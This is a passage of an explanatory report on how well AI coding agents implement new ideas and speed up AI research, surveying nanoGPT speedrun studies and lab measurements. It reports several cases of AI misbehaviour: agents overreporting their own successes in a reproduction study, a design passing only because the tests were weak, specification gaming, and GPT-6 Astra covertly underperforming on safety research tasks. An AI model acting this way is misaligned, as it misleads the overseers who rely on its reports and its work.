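*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, puts agents in a position closer to Karpathy's. It gives them the code released with published papers, minus the part that carries out each paper's main idea, which they have to replace. The 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science, including machine learning, databases and security. An agent has five hours and can submit a version at any time for a score on a development set. To pass, its final version has to beat the published code on every measure, including on inputs the agent hasn't seen.

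Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs. Every other agent passed fewer than half, and 16 tasks had no passing runs. Passing is a much harder standard than recovering part of a speedup, so agents have clearly improved since June 2025. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores don't measure the exact improvement.

An agent can implement the idea and still fail the task. In a task on a method for generating video faster, GPT-6 Astra's version was faster and more accurate on average than the original code, but it failed because two clips fell short on image quality. Agents can also pass with a different method. In a task on private database lookups, Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced part of each reply with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and made the replies much smaller than the original code did.

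The setup also removes some of the difficulty that Karpathy described. In the video task, the deleted functions are still declared and the surrounding code still calls them, so the agent knows where its code belongs and what inputs it will receive. This is similar to Karpathy placing his cursor for autocomplete. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) gives a model even more direction, with a single function to write, its inputs, the source paper's description of the algorithm and the rest of the repository. By contrast, someone adding rotary embeddings to nanochat would also have to find and change the old code that conflicts with them.

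An unstated assumption still caused trouble in one of the passing solutions. The task was to design a circuit that chooses which network packet to send next. Claude Opus 5.5's circuit was the fastest, but it needed more hardware than the other passing designs and couldn't handle the queue sizes the original was built for. It passed because the tests didn't include queues that large.

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the less well-defined task of extending the research in an existing paper's codebase. The 2026 version concludes that agents still can't handle realistic extensions "without substantial human guidance".

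### Misunderstanding the idea or misfitting it

Karpathy's reply suggests that models understand an idea but fail to fit it into the code. The speedrun hints allow a rough check of this because they described the same changes in pseudocode and in ordinary text, and the pseudocode left less to work out. o3-mini recovered 40% to 43% of the speedup with pseudocode and 16% to 26% with text, so part of its difficulty was turning a description into an algorithm. Since it still missed more than half of the speedup with pseudocode, it probably also had trouble fitting the changes into the script.

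Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model label the main outcome of each of their 400 runs.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Followed the paper but missed its number | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or file | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
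| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Running the wrong experiment is the clearest sign that an agent misunderstood the paper. Installation failures have more to do with getting code to run on a particular machine, and five of MiniMax-M2.7's happened because packages weren't available for the processor type in the researchers' cluster. Most of the other labels could cover either a misunderstanding of the paper or trouble with the machine. The 76 near misses may not be agent errors, since results vary between runs and some papers may be wrong.

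The most common clear mistake was leaving a method unchecked, which happened 63 times, 38 of them in the group of papers without code. Failed runs used only 29% of their computing time allowance on average, so agents weren't short of time. Their own reports were also unreliable, claiming 128 successes when an audit confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overreported, claiming 43 successes when it had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when it had 27.

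Successful agents that had to rebuild a method compared the new component with a figure from the paper before starting a long run. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) turns this into a written procedure that divides the paper into separate targets and specifies the evidence an agent needs before marking one as matched.

Rotary embeddings need this kind of check inside the repository as well as the test of the function. Once the old position vectors are removed, moving a word further back in the text should change how much attention a later word gives it in the model's first layer. If the agent has confused heads with positions, the amount of attention will stay the same. The check takes seconds and would catch the mistake before anyone paid for a training run.

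## Whether agents find new training methods

An agent that adds rotary embeddings to a script is using a method already known to work, but an agent looking for a new method has to try ideas that may not work, and most don't. Zhao and colleagues tested agents on known speedrun improvements, and other groups have since let agents look for new ones.

### Where the speedrun's gains came from

In April 2026 METR classified the 77 records set since May 2024, which had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Each record builds on the one before, so the speedups multiply. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and invented ideas 1.6. These multiply to about 32, which matches 31 apart from rounding. Logarithms turn the factors into shares of the total:

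share from invented ideas = ln 1.6 / ln (6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6) ≈ 14%

By the same calculation, imported ideas account for about 55%. Ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate sped up training by a factor of about 21, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One record, which made training 30% faster, came mostly from switching to PyTorch's FlexAttention.

Contestants spent the first 20 records catching up with published research, and METR counts only one of those, Muon, as invented, compared with 33% of the records from January 2025 on. METR later estimated that invented changes took about eight times as much human effort per 1% of speedup as imported ones, though many of the effort estimates came from a language model.

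### Records credited to agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. All four systems were built specifically for research or optimization, unlike general coding agents such as Claude Code.

| System | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Work shared between GPUs, and the strength of connections that skip layers |
| Locus | The loss calculation, which it merged into one GPU program |
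| Aster | The way GPU programs read memory |
| Station | The minimum learning rate, and the length of the training text early on |

The gains were small. *Aster* (2026) reports a cut from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, or 1.6%, and lists 1.3% for Hiverge and 0.9% for Locus. Aster's version computed the same things with less waste, so it wasn't a new training method. Station's most useful find may have been a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled code ignore a setting called `window_size`.

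METR rated all four contributions shallow or moderate, and none as invented, but warned against reading much into four cases. If a third of recent records contain an invented idea, four randomly chosen records have a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance of containing none, so agents as inventive as the human contestants could easily have produced this result. The leaderboard also omits failed attempts, the computing power the agents used and how much their human partners directed them.

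In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) do report novel ideas from models. They had OpenAI's o3 repeatedly modify the best scripts found so far, starting from the speedrun's leading code of August 2025. After about 900 scripts, the training time fell from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds. The main change was storing large weight matrices at lower precision, a standard way to save time.

The more original ideas came from runs with other models. GPT-5 proposed a new way to divide text between attention heads: every head reads a small shared part, and the heads take turns receiving the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's script predicts how difficult each token is and spends more computation on the hard ones. A comment in its code describes this as a "Revolutionary idea". Jin and colleagues report that both scripts ran, which is much easier to achieve than faster training, and they don't consider either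 idea groundbreaking on its own.

The search did better when the model had to describe an idea in words before writing any code. More of the scripts then crashed, but those that worked were faster. Part of the difficulty was therefore implementing the bolder ideas, as it was when agents tried to follow the hints in the reproduction benchmark.

### Competing with access to human ideas

The speedrun also has an optimizer track. The model architecture and training data are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights and related settings such as the learning rate. The winner reaches a loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Faster GPU code doesn't help, so the kind of improvement Aster made wouldn't count here.

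Most entries start from Muon. An optimizer turns the gradients into a matrix of changes for each block of weights, and that matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Its singular values measure this strength. Muon pushes them all toward 1, so that training also makes progress in the weak directions. One version in the agents' code first scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies this formula to each value x:

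x′ = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A value of 0.5 becomes 0.828 after one round and 0.999 after two. A value of 0.05 roughly doubles each round until it also gets close to 1.

*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two weeks of agents working on this track. The company used Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agents completed about 10,000 training runs on 14,000 GPU-hours of idle computing power. Claude Code reached 2,930 steps and Codex reached 2,950, compared with the best human result of 2,990.

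| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First session, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First session, after exchanging notes | | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | No improvement | No improvement |
| Continuation with earlier notes and results | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Final continuation | 2,930 | 2,950 |

In the session for new ideas, every proposal had to pass a novelty check before an agent could try it. The agents wrote many proposals, but none beat the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that agents were very good at tuning and combining methods, but needed new records set by humans to keep improving.

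Much of the 2,930-step record came from other people's work. In the sessions that set records, the agents could read pull requests, which are code changes that contestants propose in public. Claude Code's final script relied on Contra-Muon, a variant it found in a pull request after Prime Intellect had restarted it. Prime Intellect asked both agents to write thank-you notes, and in its note Claude called that contestant's work "literally the backbone" of its final version. Human contestants also borrow from one another, so the agents broke no rule. But the record shows only that the agents could combine and tune other people's methods better than the contestants had, not that they could invent one.

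The agents were also slow to take small conceptual steps. NorMuon evens out the rows of the matrix after Muon has adjusted the singular values, and MuonEq does something similar beforehand. Trying the same operation one step earlier would have been a natural experiment after NorMuon, but Codex tested the two methods 74 hours apart, and Claude Code's helper agent found MuonEq in the public pull requests.

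The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. Excess code in nanochat mostly annoyed the reader, but here some of it made training worse. After a thorough round of removals and some retuning, Claude Code's final script needed about 20 fewer steps, which is a third of its 60-step lead over the best human result. Such rounds made up only about 5% of all runs. An agent that keeps whatever improves the score has no reason to recheck an older part, even if a newer one now does the same job.

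Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude Code kept stopping to ask for directions despite instructions to continue, and spent about 22 hours of its first session idle. Codex kept going but could spend hours on the same few settings. Prime Intellect called the experiments "pretty yolo" and regarded the results as a lower bound on what agents could do.

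### Competing without the internet

For its next experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access, leaving only a connection to the model itself. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models in August 2026. Each run had eight GPUs. The agents started from a tuned script that needed 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, in a pull request that was still open.

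To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe with eight seeds it couldn't choose. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so that a recipe that wasn't good enough would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

Prime Intellect scored each model by how much of the distance to the human result it covered:

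gap closed = (baseline steps − agent's steps) / (baseline steps − human steps)

For Claude Fable 5, which got down to 2,726 steps, this gives:

(3290 − 2726) / (3290 − 2600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%

The table takes a selection from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Best result (steps) | Gap closed | Steps after 24 hours | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 8.7 |
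| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 1.1 |

The ranking of the top two models is uncertain. Fable 5 had three times as long as Opus 5, and after 24 hours they were 35 steps apart, less than the roughly 54 steps that typically separate two runs of the same model at that point. The wider gaps are more convincing, since GPT-5.6 Sol worked for six days without matching what Fable 5 reached in one day. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and extended only the best, so the table shows what a model can do on a good attempt.

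Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas and differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models would reject an idea after testing it on a single seed, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful change, evening out the matrix rows, because of mistakes in its own scaling. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when the result looked promising.

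The agents also retested old conclusions. Opus 5 retuned β₂ after the rest of the recipe had changed and set a new record. Kimi K3 removed two components from its previous record because a newer component had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone, and some of the pairs worked. The agents had lacked these habits in May.

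Prime Intellect's instructions to the agents slightly overstated how noisy the results were. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and those runs were concentrated near the top of the ranking. Repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPU calculations don't repeat exactly, but this variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. Prime Intellect deliberately left this out of the instructions, and the agent also discovered it in 42 runs. An agent that knows this can test two recipes on one seed and find a small difference that would otherwise take many runs to detect.

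Kimi K3 used a small simulation to improve the formula that adjusts Muon's singular values. The standard version left them between 0.68 and 1.13, and K3's coefficients narrowed the range to between 0.9991 and 1.0009. K3 had a good theoretical reason to expect this to improve training, but the loss in real training rose from 3.28684 to 3.28895, and K3 accepted that result.

Even so, Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. Every successful ingredient resembled something already published. The company called the lack of novelty surprising and couldn't tell whether the cause was the speedrun or a limit of the models. A model without internet access can still use what it learned in training, and a more recently trained model may know methods that an older one doesn't.

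GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments. Its 2,950 steps in May would count as closing 49% of the gap on the August scale, compared with the 8.1% it managed alone. Access to human ideas probably explains some of that difference, but in May it also had two weeks, far more computing power and people who intervened. In its first May session, it got down to only 3,296 steps before the agents exchanged notes, even with the pull requests available. Reading may also limit creativity, since agents that Prime Intellect gave a tool for searching papers seemed slightly less creative than those without it.

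### Lower scores on other tests

Intology, the company behind Locus, built a benchmark from the speedrun and got a much lower figure. The agents it tested recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made in five months, according to a summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*. The agents had about 2.7 days on one eight-GPU machine without internet access. They included Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch, and they used most of their computing power to tune settings. Claude Code and autoresearch considered new algorithms more often than Codex did, but they too usually avoided implementing them.

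In July 2026, METR compared how much it costs agents and people to speed up training. From interviews with two contestants and a language model's estimates, it calculated that people need about 16 hours of work to make training 1% faster. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000, including the cost of GPUs, to improve the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. At the human rate, $10,000 should make training about 4% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved roughly 1.5% and GPT-5.5 roughly 1%.

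METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which people and an agent would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had no horizon, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% gain for $1,000, the two leading horizons would fall below $200.

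The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He rejected changes that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target. He described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs" and as less useful for other models than a typical human contribution.

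A useful method should help more than one script, so *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires each improvement to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change one component and can see the code of strong human methods. On each measure, an agent scores 0 for matching the weakest of these methods and 50 for matching the strongest. The best human methods average 42.6 rather than 50 because no single method is best on every measure.

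Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0 on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9, with three test runs per task. Despite its average, Opus 4.6 beat the best human methods in robotics, and in optimization and theory, where it scored 50.1 against 41.3. When Lyu and colleagues asked for careful tuning instead of a new method, the weaker models' scores rose, while those of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed about the same.

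Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined the methods they had seen and presented the result as new. Truly new components were rare, and agents usually didn't explain why these should help. More attempts raised scores on easier tasks but soon stopped helping. In one experiment, four of the five models did worse when they could divide their computing budget between small trial runs and large ones, as researchers do.

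Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, looked at which part of a training program agents choose to change. They gave agents four hours with each of ten research repositories, then trained a model with the modified code for up to 12 hours. A useless model scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. The average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent did worse than the original algorithm.

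Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 altered only settings, the length of training or the size of the model, and not how the model learns. These averaged 0.126, while those that changed the learning process averaged 0.226. The share of submissions that changed the learning process rose from 8% to 64% with more reasoning effort, so agents can evidently work on the algorithm but seldom try at low effort. Chi and colleagues also cite a comparison in which autoresearch's edits did worse than two standard tuning methods, much as the critic on Hacker News had predicted.

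### Why the figures differ

Fable 5's 81.7% and the 9.3% in NanoGPT-Bench look contradictory, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the agents had | Budget | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | Human pull requests and occasional help | Two weeks, 14,000 GPU-hours | Best human result | 2,930 steps against 2,990 |
| Prime Intellect, August | A tuned script, no internet | Up to 8.7 days on 8 GPUs | Human gain over that script | 81.7% of the gap |
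| *NanoGPT-Bench* | An earlier speedrun script, no internet | 2.7 days on 8 GPUs | Five months of human progress | 9.3% recovered |
| METR | The March 2026 record | $10,000 over five days | Cost of human work | About 1.5% faster |
| Lyu and colleagues | Code of strong human methods | Three test runs | Best human methods | 36.0 against 42.6 |
| Chi and colleagues | A research repository | Four hours on one GPU | A perfect result | 0.250 out of 1 |

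The choice of comparison alone can make a result look strong or weak. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 564 out of 3,290, or 17%. That is 81.7% of the human improvement, because people had cut only 690. On the scale that Chi and colleagues use, with zero steps as the perfect result, Fable 5 would score:

0.1 + 0.9 × 564 / 3290 = 0.254

This is almost the same as Opus 5's average of 0.250. Some of the benchmark's perfect results are as impossible as training a model in zero steps. A perfect score on one task requires a language model to predict every token of a text with certainty. A score of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a good researcher would have scored near 1, and the benchmark has no human scores for comparison.

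The results also depend on the starting point. Prime Intellect's August agents began with a plain script, and much of what they needed to find had probably been published. METR's agents began with a script that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were gone. The models also changed quickly. GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest models in METR's test, but after 24 hours on the optimizer track, Fable 5 had closed five times as much of the gap as GPT-5.5 had.

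### What would count as new

The studies also apply different standards of novelty. METR counts an idea as invented if its core originated in the speedrun. One of its examples, Bigram Hash Embedding, gives the model extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens. It combines a 2017 technique with ideas from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Prime Intellect looked for something "fundamentally new" in the August runs, so it could have dismissed such a combination as similar to existing work.

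By METR's looser standard, about 20 of the 77 speedrun records contain an invented idea. Many of the others are modest. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists records for reducing the batch size, installing a newer version of PyTorch and changing one constant from 30 to 15. The human results in these comparisons are also the best work of dozens of people over two years. A typical contestant working alone for a week would probably not invent a method either.

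An idea can be new to one field and familiar in another. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable's work on a competition to train an image classifier quickly. In four of five runs, Fable began with small images and enlarged them as training went on. The early steps ran much faster, which more than made up for the few extra steps needed. Contestants in a similar competition with larger images had done this for years, but it did not appear in the public history of this one. Under METR's scheme, the technique would count as imported or adapted, as most human records do.

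An agent can change how a model learns without inventing a new training method. A summary of Chi and colleagues' benchmark, also titled *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), describes an agent that had to improve a program trained by reinforcement learning. The agent replaced that method with imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, and DAgger, which collects further examples as the model practises. The resulting model got a perfect score. Both techniques are well known, so the agent's contribution was recognizing that they suited the problem, which is what much useful research engineering consists of.

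In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent watches a model train and rewrites the optimizer's code along the way, for example when the loss suddenly jumps. On image and language tasks for which nobody had tuned a recipe, it matched or beat the best standard recipe. Some of the rules it writes may be new, but each is made for a single training run. People came up with the part that other researchers can reuse, which is the idea of putting an agent inside the optimizer.

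The largest recent advance in the main speedrun came from a human contestant, Brunborg, who cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds in October 2026 by giving the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. This made training six times as fast, a larger speedup than the 5.4 times or so from all the earlier records since the start of 2025 combined. Predicting text from n-grams is much older than neural language models, and retrieving helpful text for a model is also common. A strict judge could therefore call the record a recombination of known methods, but the agents in these studies produced nothing comparable.

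None of the benchmark comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they can't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 are more inventive. In a fairer test of novelty, experts would use METR's scale to rate a mix of agent and human changes from the same track, with the names removed. Prime Intellect has published the records of its August runs, and the human pull requests are public, so most of the material is already available.

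## What this means for automating AI research

If Karpathy's trouble with nanochat was typical, agents at the time were worse at improving AI architectures than at almost any other programming. This matters because many people expect agents to automate AI research, which would speed up the development of better agents. In the October 2025 interview, Patel connected this expectation with Karpathy's experience, saying that people see Claude Code build entire web applications and imagine a million such agents inside OpenAI or DeepMind "finding little architectural tweaks".

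His argument comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

- AI research consists of writing code that nobody has written before.
- Coding agents are at their worst with such code.
- Agents will therefore speed up AI research less than their success with ordinary software suggests.

Karpathy agreed, and said that new code is "what we're trying to achieve when we're building these models". He saw agents as the latest of many programming tools, including compilers and search engines, that gradually relieve people of low-level work.

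The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that he had also seen models repeatedly attempt the same unwanted change. He thought it reasonable for a model to assume that almost nobody writes their own version of DDP, but said it should drop the assumption once someone corrects it. He accepted the argument as "relevant evidence" for slower progress. However, he presumed that Karpathy had very high standards and worked on "unusually hostile" problems, and he thought models could still give AI research a big boost just by answering questions and helping with debugging.

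The argument works only if "code that nobody has written before" means the same thing in both premises. In the loosest sense, it covers every new program, including a login page. In a narrower sense, nanochat was new because it arranged known ideas in an unusual way. A new optimizer is new in an even stricter sense. Agents have had trouble with both of these last two kinds of code, but research may involve much more of one kind than the other.

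### How much research work is new code

OpenAI described its research process in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs during training and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. Only the design step always requires a new idea, but the other steps can still involve unusual code because a laboratory's infrastructure is private.

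OpenAI also sorted the tokens its agents produced by type of research work. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, technical help and monitoring of training runs notably so, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total. Tokens are a poor measure of how researchers spend their time, though. An agent that monitors a run overnight may produce a lot of text but save a researcher only a few minutes of checking charts, while a decision about what to study next may take one sentence to write down.

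Anecdotal evidence from OpenAI gives some reason to think that agents can debug unfamiliar code. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. In 2026, attendance fell, one team stopped holding them, and researchers posted fewer questions in a main support channel. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at this troubleshooting, even though the infrastructure is private. But broken experiments often produce error messages, which can make debugging easier, and OpenAI may have trained its models on some of its own code, which would make it less unfamiliar to them.

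Much research also reuses known methods. By METR's classification, they accounted for over half of the progress in the nanoGPT speedrun. A second measure comes from *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave open-ended problems to 24 people with experience in machine learning research and had a language model classify their solutions.

| Type of solution | Meaning | Share of human solutions |
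|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way the literature doesn't | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of a published component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains a component that doesn't exist in the literature | 0% |

Most of these solutions were therefore new in the same way as nanochat. The experts had only 40 hours of computing on one GPU, and a longer project might allow more invention.

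Some progress in AI needs little new code. Karpathy told Patel that he rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. He halved its error by adding algorithms from the next 33 years, but further gains took ten times as much training data and much longer training.

So research does consist largely of new code, but most of that code combines existing ideas in new ways rather than introducing new ones. Still, a rare advance can matter out of proportion to its share of the work, as Brunborg's n-gram hints did in the speedrun.

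### Where OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has the best data on agents at work in a laboratory. It estimates how often agents, working without human help, finish the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Task | Period in 2026 | Completed without help |
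|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | August to mid-October | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. The 54-point gap between this work and monitoring seems at first to fit Karpathy's account, since an agent can monitor a run without writing much code.

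But code for serving models isn't rare. Public projects such as vLLM do the same job, and the basic techniques are well known. OpenAI's version is unfamiliar mainly in its private conventions, which may well cause trouble. It is also hard for ordinary reasons, since it has to be fast and give correct answers on expensive hardware. A human engineer would probably also find it harder than watching a chart.

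Task length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In October, the success rate was only 11 points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, so length could explain the gap only if the serving tasks were much longer than the monitoring tasks. OpenAI could separate the other causes by dividing the serving tasks into those that resemble public code and those that depend on its own conventions. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, agents should do far worse on the second group even when the tasks are equally long and strict.

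The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose that in March they gave agents 50 routine tasks and 50 unusual ones, and the agents completed 40% of the routine tasks and 6% of the unusual ones. The overall rate would be 23%. If the researchers then kept the unusual tasks for themselves, the rate would rise to 40% even if the agents hadn't improved. But OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which should have pushed the rate down. Better agents therefore probably explain some of the rise, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

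An agent that can't finish a task unaided may still save a researcher a lot of time, even if the researcher has to correct it twice in an afternoon. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one human intervention. However, Karpathy's experience with nanochat shows that agents don't always save time.

OpenAI also interviewed its researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they complained of "AI slop" and weak research judgment. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is accurate, agents contributed to research ideas as well as code, although the reported comments don't show how original the insights were.

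Poor research work can also have a different cause. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research, and associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts.

### From faster coding to faster research

Agents could write unfamiliar code perfectly and still speed up research less than expected, because researchers do other things besides coding. If coding takes a share c of their time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

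overall speedup = 1 / (1 − c + c / s)

If coding takes half of research time and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would be only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that faster coding can raise Anthropic's output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. This calculation assumes that agents help only with coding, but at OpenAI they also monitor runs and answer technical questions.

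Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an estimate of how much of the company's research and development its own model does, the method behind it, and two other measures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The exact percentage deserves some caution because it depends on a model's ratings of its own developer's work.

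METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used access to internal evidence to examine the separate question of whether all this produces better models faster. The main result, according to The Rundown AI, was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But there was no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

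That figure is large enough to rule out the strongest reading of Patel's argument, that agents are nearly useless for research, unless something other than AI assistance caused most of the acceleration. It is compatible with the weaker reading, because code output has apparently grown much more. In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user read OpenAI's November charts as showing that lines of code per contributor had risen roughly eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is a weak source, and lines of code are a bad measure of progress, especially since agents pad their work. If the user read the charts correctly, though, a shortage of computing power or of ideas worth testing seems more likely to be the bottleneck than unfamiliar code.

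In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) also distinguishes engineering from ideas. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at programming large groups of GPUs, which is close to the work that agents got wrong in nanochat. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

### Choosing the next experiment

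A researcher also has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure these decisions separately from coding, using eight problems such as choosing training data or adapting an existing model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and the same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code every time. The person or model then reads the results and proposes the next experiment, until the work has used 40 hours on one GPU or five days have passed.

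At least two of the 24 experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The main score compares how much GPU time each side needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU time / model's GPU time

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, which is like taking about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between problems. Each Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly in salary.

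This is good evidence that a model can choose experiments well when someone else has chosen the problem and how to score it. Hiding the code from the models doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it did both jobs itself. However, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the tasks quick to score, and they didn't test whether models can choose a worthwhile problem.

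Models also handled noise worse than the best experts. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. In Prime Intellect's August experiment, the stronger models did repeat borderline tests, perhaps because their instructions covered noise.

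Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions among the 540 model submissions they classified, or among about 1,600 more experiments, including failures, from the best runs. But the human experts hadn't invented anything either, so TasteVal can't show that people are more original. It shows that a researcher can beat experts on problems like these by choosing and combining published methods well.

### Proofs of open problems

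The strongest evidence against a general limit on originality comes from mathematics. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had no earlier solution that the models could have been trained on.

The problem concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

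determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger matrices, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only several thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

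Aaronson's post also covers a result closer to programming, a faster algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". An algorithm is a method that code can carry out, so models can devise new methods in at least some cases.

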